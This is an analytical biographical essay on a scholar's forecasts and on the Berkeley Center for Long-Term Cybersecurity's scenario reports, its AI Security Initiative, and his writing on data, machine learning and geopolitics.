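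Forecasters and scenario planners have since looked for ways to combine their methods. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that uses scenarios to imagine different futures and probability forecasts to judge which events are coming. The ferry company could ask forecasters how likely the legislature is to fund the seabed survey by next June, and update its plans as the answer changed. Tetlock and Peter Scoblic took up the problem in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). Combining the methods keeps the breadth that Weber wants and adds a way to find out when events are diverging from a scenario.

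### A forecast about the business cycle

Three years before "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems", Weber made a large forecast of his own. In "The End of the Business Cycle?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1997), he argued that the swings between boom and recession were shrinking. Despite the title, he predicted milder recessions, not an end to them. He thought the American combination of low inflation and very low unemployment might be the start of a worldwide trend. In his view, five developments cushioned economic shocks: smarter government policy, globalization, changes in employment, better information technology and the growth of emerging markets.

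The article attracted attention in Germany, where the weekly Jungle World quoted the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* calling Weber's dispute with the economist Paul Krugman the intellectual high point so far of the debate on cycles. The economist Victor Zarnowitz was skeptical. In *Has the Business Cycle Been Abolished?*, he pointed out that long expansions had repeatedly led people to expect lasting prosperity, and that these expectations had always proved wrong.

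For ten years the evidence supported Weber. The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months and reduced output by less than 1%. *Recent Trends In Economic Volatility*, the program of a Federal Reserve conference in November 2007, reported that the volatility of American economic growth had fallen by more than half since 1985. Economists disagreed about how much of the decline came from better technology, better monetary policy or luck.

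The next recession began in December 2007 and lasted 18 months, longer than any other American recession since the 1930s. It reduced American output by about 4%, raised unemployment to 10% and spread through much of the world. It was a wave by any reasonable standard, so the forecast was wrong as a general claim about the decades after 1997.

Part of Weber's argument is still defensible. Conversable Economist (2014) considers the view that the calmer economy was real and the crisis a rare exception. It also offers a more troubling explanation, that mild recessions encouraged companies and households to take more risks and so prepared the way for a severe one. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Daron Acemoglu*, observed that the changes that had diversified the economy had also tied people and companies more closely together. This matters for globalization, one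 of Weber's five cushions, because links that spread small losses thinly can also carry a large one between banks and countries. To follow his own method, Weber would have needed a second scenario in which a large loss spread this way.

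## The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and its scenario reports

Weber made scenarios the starting point of a research program at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The Hewlett Foundation awarded Berkeley $15 million for the center on November 20, 2014, for a term of 60 months (*For The Establishment Of The Center For Long-Term Cybersecurity*, 2014). MIT and Stanford received the same amount for their own programs. The foundation had by then committed $65 million to cybersecurity over five years, which it described as the largest such commitment by a private donor.

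The foundation thought governments and companies were too busy fighting off hackers to work out which policies would last. Each university took up a different part of this problem. MIT planned to develop measurements and models. Daniel Weitzner, who led its program, compared cybersecurity policy to environmental policy made without a way to measure carbon in the atmosphere (Schaffhauser, 2014, *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*). Stanford chose trust and the governance of networks. Berkeley proposed to study the different paths cybersecurity might take. Weber said the center would first map what the problem would mean in a few years, then encourage research to deal with it.

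Berkeley's plan was the hardest to evaluate. Researchers can discard a security score if it fails to predict which companies suffer break-ins, but they can't test a set of possible futures this way. However, measurements designed around the attacks of 2014 could easily miss whatever came next.

Weber was the center's faculty director by May 2016, according to the university announcement *Cybersecurity report imagines threat scenarios* (2016), and he still held the post in February 2019. He had left it by September 2023, when Chris Hoofnagle opened a conference on Taiwan's digital defenses as faculty director. In its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*, the center thanks Hoofnagle and Andrew Reddie for their completed terms as co-directors and welcomes Marti Hearst, then interim dean of the School of Information, as their successor.

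According to some online accounts, Weber was director for nine years. That figure is too high unless it includes work before the founding grant, because nine years from the grant would end in November 2023, two months after Hoofnagle's conference. Biographies that still list Weber as director are probably out of date.

### *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*

Work on the center's first scenarios began in May 2015, when people from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments met and sketched five stories. Three graduate students, Daniel Griffin, Elaine Sedenberg and Richmond Wong, wrote the first drafts. Weber guided them together with Jesse Goldhammer, his co-editor on *Deviant Globalization*, and Betsy Cooper, the center's executive director. More than 100 people had contributed by the time the center published *Cybersecurity Futures 2020* in spring 2016.

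The center defined cybersecurity very broadly. It expected the term to change as "national security" had after the Cold War, when that term expanded beyond nuclear deterrence to include the economy and the environment. For this reason, the center included a story about emotions in a report on computer security.

| Scenario | What has changed by 2020 | The new security problem |
|---|---|---|
| The New Normal | Internet users assume that thieves will take their data | Police can't keep up with small, personal attacks |
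| Omega | Algorithms predict what individual people will do | Attackers can manipulate people as well as machines |
| Bubble 2.0 | Advertising no longer supports internet companies, and many collapse | Criminals and companies compete for the data left behind |
| Intentional Internet of Things | Networked sensors help manage water, health care and cities | Hackers alter devices in ways that are hard to notice |
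| Sensorium | Wearable devices read people's emotions | Blackmailers and hostile governments exploit the readings |

Unlike the four combinations in the ferry example, these stories don't cover every possibility, and several could happen at once. The center acknowledged this and didn't think it useful to debate which story was likelier. Readers could use the set to find questions they had missed, but a plan that worked in all five stories might still fail in a future that none of them described.

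In *It's the year 2020...how's your cybersecurity?*, Weber and Cooper (2016) listed questions of this kind. For Bubble 2.0, for example, they asked what governments could do to keep certain datasets off the market.

Weber was less careful at the launch in Washington. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will emotions be hackable?*, he told the audience that a presidential candidate in 2020 would release her "emotional decisions" instead of her tax returns. No candidate did. He had stressed that the scenarios were not predictions, but an audience could reasonably have taken this remark as one. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, made the more durable point at the same event that people whose devices record their behavior will think about the image they project.

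### The reports for 2025 and 2030

The center wrote its next set of four scenarios in a project with the World Economic Forum and CNA, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US Navy. In 2018 the partners discussed the scenarios with experts and officials in seven cities around the world, and they published the results in February 2019. CNA's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019) lists HP and Qualcomm as sponsors and Symantec, which sold security software, as an additional supporter.

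*Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025) summarizes the four stories. In "Quantum Leap", governments fail to stop the spread of quantum computers, and criminal networks obtain them. In "The New Wiggle Room", precise data removes the small ambiguities that make social life easier, so people adopt several digital identities. In "Barlow's Revenge", some countries leave the internet to large technology companies, and others make it an instrument of the state. The story is named after John Perry Barlow, who wanted an internet free of governments. "Trust Us" puts AI in charge of security.

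The center issued another set of scenarios in August 2020, on cybersecurity after the pandemic. Lynch (2020), in *Scenarios for the Post-Pandemic Future of Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley CLCT*, recommended them to a mailing list on networked information as thought-provoking and not very technical.

The center wrote four more scenarios between January and April 2023 for *Cybersecurity Futures 2030*. With the same partners, it held workshops from May to September in Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and online for Europe. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023), published that December, lists five lead authors, including Ann Cleaveland, the center's executive director, and Dawn Thomas of CNA. Its acknowledgments credit Reddie and Ruby Booth with leading scenario development. The project continued a method Weber had brought to the center, but he is not among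 the authors, contributors or people thanked, and there is no evidence that he worked on it.

Participants in the 2030 workshops worried more about whether people could trust information than about whether they could keep it secret, and they expected cybersecurity to be less about confidentiality and more about the integrity and origin of data. Almost no participants thought it was still possible or desirable to stop personal data from circulating. Instead, they wanted people and countries to get a fair return for it. In Rwanda, participants worried that companies were developing AI models without African data. European participants asked how they could know which products were safe if they depended on foreign companies to build AI and manage their data.

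The report warned that one workshop in New Delhi could not represent India. It also found that participants mentioned AI ten times as often as other emerging technologies, and attributed this partly to recency bias, since the workshops began about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The participants may have been right about AI, but they did not need scenarios to notice it, which is awkward for an exercise meant to widen attention.

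Fortinet, Meta, Okta and Repsol funded the project with gifts. Fortinet and Okta sell security products, so they benefit when organizations worry more about attacks. In January 2024 Cleaveland presented the findings at Davos in a conversation with Fortinet's chief executive, Ken Xie. These ties don't show that the sponsors influenced the findings, but they are a reason to scrutinize any recommendation to spend more on security.

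### Two scenarios and what happened

"Trust Us" begins with a crisis in which insecurity nearly destroys the internet economy. Companies respond by handing their defenses to SafetyNet, an AI network that detects intrusions and repairs software faults in real time. People then choose between a secure internet under constant monitoring and an older one with more privacy and less protection.

The scenario was right about the technology. By late 2026, AI systems could find and repair many software faults with little or no human help. In August 2025, seven of them did so in the final of a US government contest, working on real open source programs in which the organizers had planted faults. But there was no near-collapse of the internet economy, and companies bought AI tools from many competing suppliers instead of joining a single network. Attackers also acquired AI. Merrill and Weber cite a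 World Economic Forum survey in which 47% of organizations named attackers' use of generative AI as their main concern.

The scenario's central worry about trusting a powerful protector proved reasonable, though for a different reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries. CrowdStrike's software could do this because it had deep access to the computers it protected, and SafetyNet would have had the same access to far more computers.

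By contrast, the crash imagined in Bubble 2.0, from the 2020 set, never came. Google and Meta earned far more from advertising in 2025 than in 2016. Yet Weber and Cooper's question about keeping datasets off the market became urgent in March 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy with the data of about 15 million customers among its assets. More than two dozen states sued to prevent a sale without the customers' consent. A nonprofit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought the company's assets for $305 million. A legislator who had taken Bubble 2.0 seriously in 2016 would have had nine years to write a law for this situation.

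The center wrote in 2016 that scenarios should be judged by whether they gave people insight into possible futures, not by whether they described the future accurately. So a comparison with events can't refute the scenarios, but it can show whether the center was looking at the right forces. It can also test Weber's 2019 claim that no scenario would strictly come true but that elements of each were likely to appear. That was a very safe forecast, because each scenario has many elements and he did not say which he meant.

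Merrill and Weber graded the 2025 set themselves. They credited it with anticipating sudden advances in AI and quantum computing, and the treatment of chips and AI as national assets. Their evidence for the quantum advances is that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought forward its schedule for adopting encryption that quantum computers can't break. That shows growing caution, but an agency might hurry just because replacing encryption takes years.

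They were much harder on themselves about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals had begun renting it out as a service, so attackers no longer needed much technical skill. The scenarios had concentrated on technology and neglected the business model, an omission Merrill and Weber called an "ironic and unacceptable miss". Weber had already co-edited a book that treated malware as a business.

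Their excuse for two other omissions, the pandemic and attacks through suppliers, is less convincing. They say they could not have foreseen either. But in June 2017, the year before the center held its workshops, the NotPetya attack spread around the world from a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. Pandemics were also a familiar risk, and in October 2019 the World Economic Forum, the center's partner, helped run a pandemic exercise. Better scenarios could have included both. Merrill and Weber also give no example of an organization that decided differently because of the scenarios, which would be the best evidence that they worked.

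### The AI Security Initiative

Besides writing scenarios, the center ran a Citizen Clinic, where students began in 2018 to help nonprofits and other organizations with small budgets defend themselves online. In June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to help establish 20 such clinics at American universities and colleges by 2025.

The center's AI Security Initiative, launched in 2018 or 2019, works on standards for the safe development and use of AI. Jessica Newman directed it in 2023. Much of its work supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023 to help organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. Early that year Newman published a companion to the framework, a taxonomy of what makes AI trustworthy. NIST included the taxonomy among a few outside documents in its online resource center.

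A team led by Anthony Barrett then wrote a set of risk management practices for large language models and other general-purpose systems. Such systems need separate guidance because their developers can't foresee every way customers will use them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development listed the team's work in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity writes in its annual report that the initiative "informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". Calling the framework regulation is an overstatement, since following it is voluntary. NIST's choice of the taxonomy is good evidence that the agency considered it useful to people applying the framework, but does not show that the initiative shaped the framework itself.

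The center also helps run the AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students. In 2023, one fellow worked on preventing language models from deceiving people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, helped fund the center that year. The annual report does not mention Weber, so there is no reason to attribute the initiative's positions to him.

### Weber on data and AI

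Weber's own writing on AI is mostly about which countries will profit from it. In *Data, development, and growth* (2017), published in the journal *Business and Politics*, he compared data to traded goods. Some countries export raw data and import the valuable products that others make from it, and he argued that this imbalance affects their economic development. The Hewlett Foundation helped fund the work through the center.

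Weber (2018) explained the mechanism a year later in *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?*, using the example of a company with an excellent map application. People who use the application generate data that improves it, which attracts more users. The company also attracts the best engineers, because it has the best data and the most interesting problems. The tires of a self-driving car wear out with use while its algorithms improve, so most of the profit should go to whoever supplies the algorithms.

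Weber expected the leader to pull away from its competitors at an accelerating rate. He thought talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China missed the more important division between those two countries and everyone else. He doubted that France or Italy could produce a rival to Google or Baidu without enormous state support. He thought poorer countries were in a worse position because he saw no path from low-wage manufacturing to machine learning like the one Japan and South Korea had taken from simple factories to advanced ones.

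The forecast's weak point is the value of additional data. Suppose a product's error rate halves each time its data quadruples. A leader with four times as much data as its competitor might have an error rate of 1%, while the competitor's is 2%. If both then quadruple their data, the rates fall to 0.5% and 1%. The leader has added far more data, yet the gap has shrunk from one percentage point to half a point. Weber recognized that no feedback loop runs forever, but he treated this as a caveat, even though the whole forecast depends on how soon the loop reaches its limits.

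His account fits language models only in part. The United States and China lead, and few other countries have companies near the front. But developers trained these models largely on text from the public internet, so a newcomer could start without millions of users. Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and within months it released a model that developers widely used. People also carry knowledge between companies. Merrill and Weber admitted in 2025 that their scenarios had missed how researchers moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would speed up the whole field. In 2018 Weber had expected talent to gather at the leader, but he had not considered the effects of people leaving.

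In 2019 he published two joint works on the same theme. In *Data, Rivalry and Government Power*, Weber and Nicholas (2019) expected machine learning to start a new era of rivalry, especially between the United States and China, a contest Weber had given less prominence the year before. *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, 2019), which Weber co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, divides machine learning into five stages: collecting data, storing it, preparing it, training algorithms and developing applications.

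The Carnegie paper is more hopeful about poorer countries than Weber was when writing alone. It suggests they could start by collecting data and labeling images, since a worker doesn't need English to classify a picture. Its figures give limited support to this. Of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the largest online market for such tasks, 75% were in the United States and 16% in India, while the Philippines and Venezuela each had well under 1%. The paper also used highly cited patents to measure research quality, and counted 28,031 groups of them for the United States and 691 for China. These counts were a poor guide to what Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would soon achieve.

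By 2025 Weber was paying more attention to how people would live with AI. He and Merrill ended their review with three tensions to watch until 2030. Countries want control over their own technology but need it to work with other countries' technology. The most capable AI systems may also be the hardest to understand, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for what those systems do. People also disagree about which decisions to leave to machines, in fields from content moderation to protecting power grids and other infrastructure.

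The last two come close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. But neither the 2018 essay nor the 2025 review discusses alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Weber may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, so their absence from two short pieces is weak evidence of his opinion. In 2018 he explained that he preferred the term "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" because it "carries fewer science-fiction connotations".
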